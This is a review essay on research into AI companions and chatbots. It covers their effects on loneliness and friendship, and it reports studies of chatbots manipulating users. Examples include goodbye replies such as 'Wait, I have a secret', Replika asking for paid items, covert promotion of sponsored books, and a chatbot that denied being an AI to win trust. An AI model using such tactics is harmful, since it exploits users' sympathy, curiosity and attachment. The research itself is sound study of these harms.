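In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a very small effect. If loneliness scores followed a bell curve, about 54 per cent of the two-week group would be less lonely than the one-day group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

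They also reported seeing people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and having slightly more social support. In short daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people, and this difference grew over the fortnight. The average difference in time spent socialising was small enough to be chance, although it also grew as the days passed. Neither emotional state nor general wellbeing changed detectably.

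Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company. About 84 per cent used it mostly for productivity, and only 3 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The most likely explanation is therefore that AI had been replacing small requests for help. Without ChatGPT, someone who wants a recipe may ring a parent, and someone stuck for ideas at work may ask a colleague. Those conversations can then move on to other subjects.

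Participants' own accounts give some support to the explanation that AI had replaced contact with other people. In about 8 per cent of their comments, people who had given up AI for two weeks described turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from it. In 19 per cent, they described seeking more interaction generally. But 42 per cent of the comments reported little or no change, and some people credited spending less time on their devices, which could have had an effect even if AI had not replaced anyone.

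People who had used ChatGPT for many hours a day benefited no more than lighter users. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the displacement hypothesis, in which every hour with a chatbot is an hour lost to other people. It is easier to explain if the harm comes from no longer asking people for things, because a ten-second question to a chatbot can replace a half-hour phone call.

Two weeks after the ban ended, the people who had gone without AI for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They said they were using AI less, but ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use between the groups. They may have kept up some of the contacts they had made. But only 442 of the original 625 people answered this survey, so the apparent lasting effect may be partly due to who replied.

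The trial has other limits. It included only people who agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded those most attached to a chatbot. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and reported their own loneliness and social contact. Those who abstained for two weeks might have expected to become more sociable and remembered the period accordingly. Dropout was also uneven. In the main trial, 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey.

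This is still the most direct evidence that AI use displaces contact between people, because the researchers randomly assigned who lost access to AI, and losing it increased that contact. The finding applies mainly to practical uses of AI. Taking a companion away from someone who relies on it for comfort could have a very different effect, such as the grief that followed when some companies changed their chatbots.

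### A year with Character.AI

Companionship was far more central for the people in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and 439 of them again about a year later. People who talked to its characters intensively at the first survey tended to be doing so at the second. Intensive users at the second survey also tended to spend less time with other people in person and to have lower wellbeing.

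Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link with wellbeing ran through time spent with people. The method multiplies two associations. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. The indirect effect is therefore:

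−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

On a wellbeing scale with a standard deviation of 10, this amounts to a fifth of a point. The results were similar when the researchers looked at companionship or sharing personal information instead of intensity of use. They also separately calculated the indirect effects of initial use on later wellbeing through continued use, which were −0.02 to −0.03.

The researchers conclude that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the links with wellbeing, but its role appears smaller from their coefficients. After they accounted for contact, a direct association of −0.06 remained between intensity of use and wellbeing, so the path through contact makes up only about 30 per cent of the total association. The direct association was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could have produced it, but it was still the larger of the two estimates.

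Mediation analysis also cannot establish that chatbots caused people to see less of each other. Zhang and colleagues measured time with others only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and wellbeing. A man who moved to a new city three months before that survey might see fewer people, talk to Character.AI more in the evenings and be less happy than he was. He would count as an example of displacement in the analysis, although the move caused all three changes. Low mood could also come first, leading someone to avoid friends and then turn to a chatbot.

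The second survey also retained only 37 per cent of the original participants. Most of the others had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, so few seem to have dropped out because of the study itself. But those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for such differences statistically, but they could not tell whether the missing people had found new friends or become more isolated.

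### Which comes first

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year, with up to four surveys spaced four months apart. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that between 26 and 30 per cent of respondents in each survey had recently used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

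People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterward. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He advised against calling this a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be increasing both isolation and chatbot use.

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is better than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question and social connection with a broader measure. People who scored worse on either measure went on to use chatbots more. Greater chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation, but not a significant fall in social connection.

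Elizabeth Dunn's explanation in the Association for Psychological Science article is that a person's general sense of connection is more stable and therefore harder to shift. This may be right, but the weaker result could also be a false positive, since Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. They did check some obvious alternative causes, including breakups, relocations and becoming a parent, and found that chatbot use did not rise after these events.

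Heavier users were lonelier in the trial by Fang and colleagues, possibly because lonely people turn to chatbots more. People often seek out companion apps when they are lonely, which could also make the apps look more harmful in surveys than they are. De Freitas and colleagues found mentions of loneliness in almost 20 per cent of Replika's app reviews, against 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT's.

### Seeing friends as often but enjoying it less

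Chatbots might also affect friendships without reducing the time people spend together. Someone used to a chatbot's instant agreement may find it harder to put up with a friend who is busy, misunderstands a story or takes the other person's side in a dispute. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, looked for this effect in five studies with 3,075 Americans. They used a sycophantic version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which supported the user's views, and a neutral version, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the studies also included a third version that challenged the user's reasoning.

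People in the first study wanted emotional support and reassurance much more from those close to them than from AI. In the second, people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one on both. In the third, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions and then imagined, but did not have, a conversation about it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

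The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of a sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral version. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the difference was not caused by the chatbot replacing that time.

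People in the sycophantic group also did not feel significantly less understood by others. They felt more understood by the chatbot, which narrowed the gap between it and the people in their lives. Users of the neutral version rated people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot on how well they felt understood, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic version. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the chatbot raises the standard by which users judge their friends. Another possible explanation is that a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel makes the other person look worse, but the researchers found no sign of this after a single conversation in a separate experiment with 1,099 people.

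A difference of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is small, and satisfaction was one of the trial's exploratory measures. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support was most likely to matter, so someone who mostly asks a chatbot about work or films would probably experience a smaller effect. Because the comparison is between two chatbots, it supports making them less sycophantic but does not show that people would be more satisfied without a chatbot.

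Many users would resist that change. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions without being told which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If style had made no difference, about a third would have chosen it. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and that it was easier to talk to than the challenging version. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each trial conversation lasted only three exchanges, so these were first impressions, and people in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gradually lost some of their initial preference for a warmer chatbot. But letting users choose a chatbot's personality is unlikely to protect them if most pick the version with the social drawback.

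### How relief and displacement can both occur

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring loneliness at different times. Suppose a woman's loneliness is usually 40 out of 100 in the evening, and talking to a chatbot reduces it to 34 for a while. Because she has already talked about her day, she gradually stops calling her sister, and after six months her usual level is 42. A researcher who measured her before and after a chat would still record a fall of 6 points, from 42 to 36, while one who surveyed her every six months would record a rise of 2. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if nothing else is available but are a poor replacement for meals.

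No study has followed the same people through this whole sequence. There is good evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness and that lonely people tend to turn to them. Zhao and colleagues provide moderately good evidence that using AI for practical tasks displaces some human contact. The evidence that using it for companionship does the same is still correlational, and the estimated effects are small.

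A chatbot's effect on loneliness also depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. A chatbot did better than sitting alone over 15 minutes, about as well as keeping a journal over two weeks, and worse than texting another student. These findings are compatible, and they suggest that a chatbot is more likely to help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone than someone who is using it instead of replying to a friend.

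The effect of chatbots on human contact also depends on what people use them for. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then either prepared for it with AI or used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Here, using AI encouraged contact with another person instead of displacing it, whereas some participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' third study felt that talking to the chatbot had been enough.

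The effects are most uncertain for people who have few others to talk to. They have the least contact to lose, so a chatbot might help them most. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed older people in Guangzhou and found that those who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties. Among these users, however, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was most strongly linked to higher wellbeing among lonely people. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions.

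Differences in age, country and type of chatbot may explain the conflicting results, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to use AI, so the older people in Guangzhou who took up chatbots may already have been more active and curious than those who didn't. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that the loneliest people in De Freitas and colleagues' experimental research benefited most. However, people with unusually high loneliness scores tend to score closer to average the next time they are measured, so some of their improvement might have happened anyway.

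None of the randomised trials described here set out to recruit severely lonely people. A useful trial would offer them a chatbot and compare it with help from a person and with no help. De Freitas and colleagues cite a suitable form of human help, a four-week programme in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes. The calls reduced loneliness, but they cost far more than a chatbot. A health service that cannot afford callers might reasonably use chatbots instead, but it would need evidence that the benefit lasts longer than an hour.

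## Manipulation of users by chatbots

A chatbot can steer people towards something that someone else wants, such as a longer session, a vote or a purchase. Whether this wrongs them depends partly on how the chatbot steers them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Suppose a woman tells a companion app that she is going to bed. The chatbot would be persuading her to stay if it pointed out that she has an interview in the morning and hasn't practised the question she was worried about, because she can weigh that reason and reject it. It would be manipulating her if it begged her to stay, saying it would be lonely, because that plays on her sympathy with a claim that is probably false. Threatening to delete her saved conversations unless she stayed would be coercion, which changes her options without interfering with her judgement.

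People who manipulate others usually mean to, but a language model may produce clinging replies without anyone having chosen the tactic, because it learned from novels full of clinging lovers or because its training rewarded long conversations. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes a chatbot's intentions as simulated and its agency as a matter of degree. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals without human-like motives. A definition of manipulation based on how the influence works does not require intent, since a clinging reply plays on a user's sympathy in the same way whether a designer wrote it or training produced it. A definition that required real intent would rule out manipulation by such systems entirely.

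Asking why a behaviour persists can help keep a definition without intent from covering too much, such as a sad song that keeps someone up late. If a training process keeps a type of reply because people who receive it stay longer, the reply's effect on people explains why the chatbot produces it, much as a motive would. Intent still matters for blame. Even if the model made no choice, a company that discovers the pattern and leaves it in place has chosen to keep it.

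Users may perceive an intention in any case. Yun and colleagues had 22 adults talk for a month to a chatbot called Day, which followed a conversational goal they did not know about. Some felt pushed when Day kept probing a subject. When the researchers revealed the goals, some felt empowered and others disenchanted, though the group was too small to show how common either reaction is.

### Conversation length as a target

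Companies make more money from adverts and subscriptions when users have longer conversations with chatbots. Some companies have published accounts of how they built chatbots to prolong conversations.

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion with which people could form lasting emotional bonds. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), Zhou, Li and colleagues explain that they optimised it for the expected number of conversation turns per session. They treated a chat as a series of decisions. At each turn the program chooses a reply, or a skill such as recommending a song, and the user's response supplies a reward. XiaoIce reached an average of 23 turns per session.

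Zhou and colleagues argue that conversation length measures long-term engagement, because they averaged it over millions of users and up to six months. A chatbot that keeps asking people what they mean may prolong today's conversation, but few people will come back to it. This answers the objection that the measure rewards tricks for prolonging conversations. However, the measure does not distinguish people who enjoy talking from people who cannot stop. For example, *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, an earlier paper (2018), presents long sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value to users, and the longest in China lasted 7,151 turns and more than 29 hours.

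Long conversations may not benefit the company that runs a chatbot. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined Microsoft's chatbot Zo and found that the people who had the longest conversations returned for fewer conversations. The data are correlational, so they cannot show that long conversations caused people to return less.

The makers of Chai, a companion app, went further and trained a model on whether people kept talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the method:

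1. They took a language model and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies dull.
2. They labelled replies from past conversations automatically. In the simplest version, a reply scored 1 if the user answered it and 0 if the conversation ended there.
3. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict that label for any new reply.
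4. When a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

When a user says goodnight, a chatbot might draft four replies. If the reward model estimates a 20 per cent chance that the user will reply to "Sleep well" and a 70 per cent chance for "Wait, I have a secret", the app sends the second, although nobody at the company wrote a rule about secrets. In live tests, choosing replies this way increased the average length of conversations by up to 70 per cent and the number of users who kept coming back by more than 30 per cent. These results do not show that the chatbot manipulated anyone, because better stories would also have this effect. Finding out whether it did requires reading the replies.

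### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how chatbots reply when users say goodbye and so make clear that they want to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. A search for 60 common expressions found a goodbye in 23.2 per cent of conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5 per cent of those with the wellbeing app Flourish, and 11.8 per cent of those from the team's loneliness research. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

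The researchers then audited six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o as a simulated user. It exchanged four messages with each chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers independently sorted the replies by tactic.

PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57 per cent, Replika in 31 per cent, Character.AI in 26.5 per cent, Chai in 13.5 per cent and Flourish in none. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is an average that excludes Flourish. Across all six apps, 374 of 1,200 replies, or 31 per cent, used at least one of the tactics.

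| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages sent after the goodbye, in the experiment below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 |
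| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on regardless | 3% | Not tested |
| None (neutral farewell) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic. Despite its name, "coercive restraint" is not coercion in the sense used above, since the user can still close the app.

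Not everyone would call all of these replies manipulative. A polite host might also say "Leaving already?" to a guest, and excluding such "premature exit" replies would reduce the total by up to a third. The two researchers agreed on how to classify almost every reply, but this only shows that they applied their categories consistently.

Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics. It is run as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), and at the time it had no adverts or paid extras, but one app is too few to establish that its business model made the difference. Of the other five apps, Chai had the lowest rate, even though its makers had published a method for choosing replies that keep people talking. They may have changed the method since 2023, but an engagement target evidently does not guarantee a high rate of clinging replies. De Freitas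 and colleagues could not tell whether the tactics came from training or from developers' instructions.

### Why people stay after saying goodbye

The researchers next tested whether the tactics work. The paper's abstract gives a total of 3,300 American adults across the experiments, but the three final samples add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

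All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The strongest was the hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, after which people sent an average of 3.60 messages, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. The paper's claim that engagement rose by up to 14 times comes from this comparison. The multiple is so large because most people who received a neutral farewell sent nothing further. People stayed for 98 seconds after the hint, compared with 16 after a neutral farewell. Most of the other tactics added less than 45 seconds.

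Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger explained part of the increase in messages that all the tactics produced, but it did not lead people to stay longer, which fits with short retorts such as "weirdo". Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt made no detectable difference, although it might after months with the same companion. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One offered to come back after eight that evening.

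A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left expected enjoyment unchanged. The tactic therefore works even on people who are not attached to the chatbot. The message is only a little theatrical if something useful follows, but it is manipulative if nothing does, because it has then exploited the user's curiosity.

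Companies might drop these tactics if users punished them for it. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the chatbot said that it needed the user, and 74 after it described grabbing the user's arm. These two tactics also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to hold the company legally liable. The "one more thing" message, the most effective tactic, did not significantly increase any of these measures. People may react differently when using a real app, but these results suggest that companies have little commercial reason to give up that tactic.

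### How many conversations this might affect

Multiplying the share of conversations that contain a goodbye by the share of goodbyes that meet a tactic gives a rough idea of scale:

11.5% × 37% ≈ 4%

23.2% × 37% ≈ 9%

On these figures, someone who has one conversation a day would encounter such a tactic between one and three times a month. The estimate is rough because the goodbye rates come from Cleverbot, Flourish and a laboratory chatbot, while the 37 per cent comes from five other apps. The 37 per cent figure also gives each of those apps equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. The audit's goodbyes came from a simulated user after four exchanges, and a chatbot may answer differently after months with a real person. Heavy users could encounter the tactics more often than the estimate suggests, since longer conversations contain more goodbyes.

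Each encounter probably takes at most a minute or two of a typical adult's time. That could matter more to a teenager who is already losing sleep because of an app, but De Freitas and colleagues tested single conversations with adults. None of these studies measured the effects of repeated exposure.

### Changing political views

Experiments on political persuasion have been much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with chatbots, most of which were told to change the participants' minds. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be persuasive. Personalisation, which gave the model information about the person's views or background, added only 0.4 points on average and never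 more than 1.

Chatbots' claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When one version of GPT-4o followed an instruction to persuade people with facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims. Telling another model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

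*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI shifted people's opinions by about 13 points, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. AI also persuaded people to give Save the Children about 15 pence more of each £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did.

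Few people can weigh 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and participants in the 2026 experiments could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This matters because offering evidence seems like persuasion rather than manipulation only insofar as the listener can check it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility, which they did not test, that people take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If people do this, some of the effect bypasses judgement, which would bring it closer to manipulation.

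Most of the change fades within months. In the 2025 research, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 research, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

These experiments also paid people to have a political argument, which few users seek out. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a general chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject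 came up naturally.

The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason is that the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. Passing remarks also had little effect on the people who did receive the arguments, moving their opinions by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

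The secret campaign also led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could have its chatbot argue harder or more often, but more users would probably notice.

This is the best evidence on covert political influence through a general chatbot, and it is a good reason not to assume that everyday use has the large effects found in paid conversations. It is weaker evidence about companion AI, because participants had used the chatbot for only a month and knew they were in a study. Someone who confides in the same companion every night gives it many more chances to influence them, and may trust it more.

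### Steering purchases

Shopping offers many opportunities for manipulation, because the user asks the chatbot for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American readers choose an e-book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a randomly chosen fifth of the books as sponsored.

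| What people used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

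The chat format alone made little difference, but the instruction to promote nearly tripled the rate seen with search. The small drop with labels could be due to chance. Only 22 per cent of people who used the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias, compared with 15 per cent of those whose chatbot was instructed to hide it. Results were similar for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

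The chatbots succeeded most often when they disparaged other books, by attaching warnings to them or describing them flatly. Tying a sponsored book to the reader's tastes was also linked to success. Personalisation has only a tiny effect in politics, but taste is a better reason for choosing a novel than for supporting a tax. The evidence on books is also weaker, because the researchers left the tactics in each conversation to the models instead of assigning them.

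People who chose a book after a chatbot's promotion were as willing as anyone else to keep it instead of taking a dollar. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots produced real conviction. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the rest, and a reader steered towards one lost little. A company selling loans or food supplements may pay most to promote the products that customers would otherwise avoid. In the groups whose chatbots had promoted books, the share of people keeping their book fell from roughly a third by about 5 percentage points after they learned about the sponsorship. Most of those who had kept their book still did, but some evidently felt that the chatbot had misled them.

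### Influence that corrects mistakes

Chatbots' ability to change minds can also leave people better informed. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than open conversation had in their own study. A rule against all persuasive chatbots would also prevent this benefit.

The benefit depends on what the chatbot tells people and what they would have heard otherwise. Human campaigners also mislead people. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Listeners could rarely tell the difference, so much of the responsibility for accuracy falls on whoever trains and instructs the model.

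This defence does not cover most of the goodbye tactics. A chatbot that begs someone to stay is not correcting a mistake or offering evidence that the person could check.

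## Exploitation of attachment, private data and children

A company can take advantage of people without misleading them. Suppose a man has talked to the same AI companion every night since his wife died, and the company raises the monthly price of keeping the companion's memory of him from $10 to $60. The notice is clear, and he pays because losing the companion would feel like a second bereavement. The company has exploited him if it can charge $60 only because he is grieving, even though it hasn't manipulated him, since he understood the offer and weighed it.

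The price can be unfair even if he gains from the deal. If he would have paid up to $80, he is still better off than he would be without the companion. Similarly, it would be unfair to charge a drowning man his house for a rescue, even though the rescue saves his life.

Charging for comfort is not unfair in itself, since therapists and novelists do it too. It is harder to defend when a company has deliberately encouraged customers to become attached to a companion, and when they cannot take that companion to a competitor.

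### Paying for affection

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that erotic roleplay was one of Replika's most popular features, and that Luka, the app's maker, at first offered it only to adults with a premium subscription. Adults who want such a product can reasonably buy it. The paper's examples of the companion itself encouraging users to spend are more troubling. In one, a user said they didn't have enough coins for a necklace, Replika replied that it wanted one, and the user promised to find a way.

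That request manipulates a user who believes that Replika wants a necklace. Another user might know that it wants nothing and still be unable to refuse. The app is exploiting this second user's attachment, even though they aren't mistaken about anything.

Companies also charge for features that matter more as a bond grows. Character.AI's subscription costs $9.99 a month and includes better memory, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's lawsuit against the app's maker. Memory is worth far more to someone a year into a relationship than to a newcomer. EMARKETER's *FAQ on AI Companions* adds that Replika and Character.AI sell extras that expand a companion's functions and personality. Still, a flat fee is fairly different from the widower's case. Setting each customer's price by how attached they are would be much closer to it, but neither source describes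 a company doing that.

Companies have recently begun testing adverts in chatbots. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* traces this from the search company Perplexity's experiments in 2024 to OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that ChatGPT would test adverts. The Office of Senator Markey warned OpenAI that adverts shown to users could "play upon their emotional connection with the chatbot". The design of OpenAI's first adverts made this prediction less likely to come true. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* describes them as labelled, separate from the replies, and absent from chats about health, mental health or politics.

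The risk would grow if adverts moved into the replies, as in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. OpenAI planned to test more conversational adverts but gave no date. In February 2026, some Character.AI users reported adverts in the middle of chats, though PiunikaWeb (2026) later reported that this might have been a bug.

| Practice | Product | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription that unlocks erotic roleplay | Replika | Up to early 2023 |
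| Companion asks for paid items or upgrades | Replika | 2017–2023 |
| Subscription with better memory | Character.AI | January 2026 |
| Adverts that subscribers can avoid | Character.AI | February 2026 |
| Labelled adverts below the chat, for US adults on the free and cheapest plans | ChatGPT | Early 2026 |
| Other adverts | Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode, Amazon's Rufus | By January 2026 |

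### What happens to confidences

People usually confide in each other gradually, as a kind response to one small admission makes the next feel safer. A chatbot can respond kindly every time, at any hour, and it will not tell mutual friends. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people shared more private information with chatbots that seemed human. They also note that AI companions often start conversations and ask probing questions to personalise their replies.

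Chatbot companies store what users type, although the conversation feels private because no other person is present. They have to keep some of it for a companion to remember anything, but they can also use it for other purposes. Chai's makers trained their reward model on users' past conversations, and OpenAI matches adverts to the subject of a chat, although it does not pass conversations to advertisers. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's maker used existing chats, including children's, to improve its language model without proper consent.

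Users may have agreed to some of this in the terms of service, but it can still be exploitative, because someone who tells a companion AI about their debts is looking for comfort, and the company profits from information they would not have given a market researcher.

Private chats can also outlast the company that collected them. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and state attorneys general responded two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The 40 attorneys general wanted any sale of the business or its data to protect users' privacy, and they reserved the right to object to a sale. The data include private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general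 did not allege that the company had already sold anyone's chats.

Leaks are a more immediate danger. In September 2024 a hacker copied the database of Muah.AI, a site for romantic and sexual chatbots. It contained about 1.9 million email addresses and users' descriptions, many of them sexual, of what they wanted from their chatbots. Anyone holding such data could try to blackmail the people it identifies.

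Regulators have also found failings less serious than a leak. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country in February 2023, citing risks to children. In April 2025 it fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million. According to EDPB's *AI*, an official summary from the European Data Protection Board, the authority found that until the suspension Luka had identified no legal basis for processing users' data and had published an inadequate privacy policy. It also found that Luka claimed to exclude minors but did not check ages, and that the checks it later introduced were deficient. These findings are much firmer than allegations in a complaint. They establish that Luka broke data protection law, but not that it sold conversations or that any particular user suffered a loss.

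### False romances

Criminals exploit the same readiness to confide. In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster contacts a stranger, builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages, and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Fraudsters choose targets partly because they are lonely, and drop people who seem sceptical or poor.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by following scripts. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from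 the chat history. None of the 34 described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Forced labour was still cheaper, and gangs left the final request for money to senior staff.

To find out whether a chatbot could win trust by itself, the researchers recruited people for a study of online relationships and had each of them text two partners for a week. One was a person and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which made typing errors, paused before replying and denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent (about ten) installed it for the chatbot and 18 per cent (about four) for the human. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the chatbot, which one of them called "a very good listener".

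A difference of six people is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff who had six hours' training and chatted as part of their job, so a professional fraudster might do better. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trial is stronger evidence that a chatbot can keep up a false human identity for a week and gain at least as much trust as a briefly trained person.

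Existing safeguards did little to prevent this. The chatbot posed as human after a single instruction not to reveal that it was an AI, and three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues. A filter that reads messages one at a time cannot distinguish a scammer's friendly questions about someone's day from a friend's.

### Replika's unwanted advances

Replika, Luka's chatbot, also sent its paid romantic content to people who had not asked for it. Zhang and colleagues extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 people posted on Replika's Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts to develop categories of harmful behaviour, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

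| Behaviour | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
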